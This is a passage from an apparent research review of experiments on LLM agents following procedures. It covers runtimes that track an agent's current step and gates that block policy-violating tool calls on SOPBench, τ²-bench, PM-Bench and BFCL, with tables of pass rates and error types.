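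Six models attempted 125 banking tasks in three arms. In the first, the prompt contained the benchmark's official text. In the second, it contained the whole compiled program as text. In the third, a separate program, the runtime, kept track of the agent's place in the procedure and showed it only the current part. The change from the first arm to the second measures the effect of how the procedure is written, and the change from the second to the third measures the effect of the runtime. The figures are percentages of tasks passed:

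| Model | Official text | Program as text | Program with runtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 70.4 | 86.4 | 92.8 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 85.6 | 85.6 | 88.8 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 81.6 | 81.6 | 84.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 79.2 | 86.4 | 85.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.6 | 68.8 | 54.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.8 | 75.2 | 48.8 |

Rewriting the procedure never lowered the score, and the gain was statistically significant for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-4o-mini. For DeepSeek, formatting the official text as code raised the score by 14.4 points without adding any content, and writing the compiled content in ordinary prose raised it by 17.6. Appending the verification instructions to the official text raised it by only 6.4, which was not significant. Much of the benefit therefore came from how the text organized the steps.

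The runtime helped the two strongest models and harmed the two weakest. Across all seven SOPBench domains, DeepSeek passed 58 tasks only with the runtime and 19 only without it. Qwen2.5-7B, tested on the six domains other than hotels, passed 59 only with the runtime and 237 only without it. Showing Qwen2.5-7B the whole program alongside the current part did not restore its score. When asked directly, it could identify its current place in the procedure, so it seems to have trouble acting on that information.

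DeepSeek's gains came almost entirely from refusals. Its correct refusals in banking rose from 68.6% to 93.0% with the program as text and to 100% with the runtime. On tasks where the agent should act, its score went from 74.4% to 71.8% with the program as text and to 76.9% with the runtime. About a quarter of these tasks failed even when the agent had the right procedure and a program tracking its current step.

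With the program as text, the six models failed about 145 tasks. Only 2 of these failed solely because the agent's calls didn't fit the required sequence, even though it reached the right final state and broke no constraint. This count excludes early actions that broke a constraint, so it doesn't cover all ordering errors. The runtime made such failures more common in weak models. GPT-4o-mini had 19, and it tended to keep checking after it had already acted.

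The runtime records early calls but doesn't block them, so these results concern guidance rather than enforcement. Yu and colleagues still recommend blocking irreversible actions that are called too early.

### What a gate blocks on τ²-bench

In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) used a gate to block calls. Qwen3-235B converted the τ²-bench airline policy into 16 rules, and the gate checked every attempted database change against these rules and the current records. The same model then served as the agent and attempted each of 50 tasks twice.

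The gate blocked 33 calls in 24 of the 100 runs. These included 14 cancellations of reservations that didn't qualify, 8 wrong compensation amounts and 6 changes to basic-economy bookings. Most of these actions would have been wrong at any point in the run, not just too early. The gate also checks the records itself, so an agent can cancel an eligible reservation without looking it up first. Rabinovich and colleagues count this as a near miss.

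One refusal did concern order. The agent tried to change the flights on a basic-economy reservation before upgrading it, and the policy forbids flight changes in basic economy. The reference solution upgrades the reservation first and then changes the flights.

With the gate, the pass rate rose from 39% to 54%, a gain of 15 points (95% confidence interval 4 to 26). No change that broke any of the 16 rules went through, but 46% of runs failed. In 35 runs the agent made a change that wasn't in the answer key, and in 21 of those it used the right tool with the wrong arguments.

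The gate made no clear difference for Qwen3.6-35B, which passed 73.0% of runs without it and 75.5% with it. Without the gate, this model made wrong changes in 57 of 200 runs. In 38 of those, the only errors were wrong arguments in calls that the policy allowed, such as changing the right reservation to the wrong flight. A gate that enforces eligibility can't help much with these errors, and the rules would have caught a violation in just 7 runs.

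### A benchmark with few state violations

PM-Bench tests whether an agent remembers to do things at the right moment during a simulated week. It has 81 scored tasks, each triggered by an event in the story, a time or a hidden condition that the agent must query. Finished tasks disappear from the menu, so the agent can't repeat them. Most failures come from missing a trigger or acting when nothing is due, rather than from violating a recorded state.

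Zhang, Kweon and Han used an F1 score to compare the agent's choices at each step with the tasks that were due. Showing Qwen3-235B a list of pending tasks and their triggers raised its score from 0.67 to 0.77. A gate that used a language model to decide which tasks were due reached only 0.70.

The same gate lowered Qwen3.6-35B's score from 0.63 to 0.55. It blocked an average of 21.5 choices per run, 16.8 of which were correct. With a gate that blocked only finished or cancelled tasks, the model scored 0.66. The first gate clearly did harm when it enforced a mistaken judgement, but all these runs repeat a single simulated week, so the exact differences may not carry over to other tasks.

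### What simulated feedback repairs

*Gecko* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lets agents rehearse a task before they call the real tools. In the rehearsal, rules and a language model check each call's arguments, and a model generates plausible results and keeps an estimate of the environment's state. Another model compares that state with a checklist for the task and reports what is still missing. The agent can retry up to three times. If a rehearsal succeeds, its plan goes into the prompt for the real attempt.

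On the basic multi-turn tasks of BFCL, a function-calling benchmark, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 61.0% to 72.0%. A majority vote over five ordinary attempts gave 66.0%, so extra attempts alone don't explain the whole gain.

The researchers examined 47 BFCL cases that failed without the rehearsal and succeeded with it:

| Task type | Error repaired | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-turn (28 cases) | Incomplete plan | 16 |
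| | Wrong arguments | 12 |
| | Wrong tool | 9 |
| | Excessive trial and error | 1 |
| Single-turn (19 cases) | Missing or extra calls | 10 |
| | Wrong argument content | 7 |
| | Missing parameters | 2 |

The error types overlap, so the 28 multi-turn cases have 38 labels between them. None of the types is specific to order. A skipped lookup could count as an incomplete plan, a wrong argument or both. The sample also contains only successful repairs, so it doesn't show how common each error was among all failures.

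Removing argument checking lowered GPT-4o's accuracy only from 72.0% to 70.5%. Removing the report on unfinished work lowered it to 61.5%, almost the level without any rehearsal. That suggests incomplete plans were the main problem, but the version without the report also accepted any attempt that contained a tool call, which would have removed most of the retries.

### A refusal also gives information

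When a gate blocks a refund, the agent learns that something was missing, and often what it was. If the agent then succeeds, the block may have helped by preventing the early refund or by giving the agent information about what to do next, so a higher success rate with a gate can't be attributed to order alone.

The τ²-bench experiment partly separates the two. Zhang, Kweon and Han tested two milder versions of the same rules in addition to the gate. All four conditions included the airline policy in the prompt.

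| How the rules reached the agent | Runs passed (%) | Forbidden changes made |
|---|---|---|
| Policy in the prompt only | 39 | 26 |
| Relevant facts and rules shown after lookups and changes | 52 | 4 |
| First forbidden call returned with a notice, identical repeat allowed | 49 | 8 |
| Forbidden calls refused | 54 | 0 |

Showing the rules without blocking anything gained 13 points, compared with 15 for the gate, and the differences among the three versions are within the margin of error. Only the refusal version prevented every forbidden change.

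Another of their experiments used a purchasing project in which some steps depend on others and the user asks for them out of order. Given only the conversation, Qwen3-235B completed 34% of 50 projects without an error. Adding a line before each response with the requested step's status (ready, blocked or already done) raised this to 96%. Adding a gate as well raised it to 98%, but the gate never refused a call, so the status line must explain nearly all of the gain.

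Blocking can also fail to help when an agent doesn't follow the instructions. In a text-based version with 15 steps, Qwen3.6-35B succeeded in 97% of projects with the gate. Moving the same instructions from the user's message to the system prompt cut this to 26%, below the 32% it achieved with the conversation alone. The gate still refused 70 attempted steps, but the projects failed because the agent left required steps undone. A low success rate with a gate can therefore mean that the agent still doesn't know which step to do first.

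Agents usually respond to a refusal. *AgentLTL* (2026) tested a gate that blocks a call and returns a warning. For every kind of rule, models repeated the blocked call on the next turn in at most 4.08% of cases. This doesn't show that they went on to meet the call's prerequisite, however. The warnings also made runs longer. DeepSeek-V4-Flash made about six extra calls, presumably per run, and a Gemma 4 model made about ten.

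Some gates change more than the order of calls. In *MENTOR* (2026), a blocked call returns advice that names a prerequisite call or supplies corrected arguments. The system also prevents the agent from declaring the task done while work remains. A higher success rate could therefore come from better ordering, better arguments or fewer early stops, and the rate alone doesn't show which.
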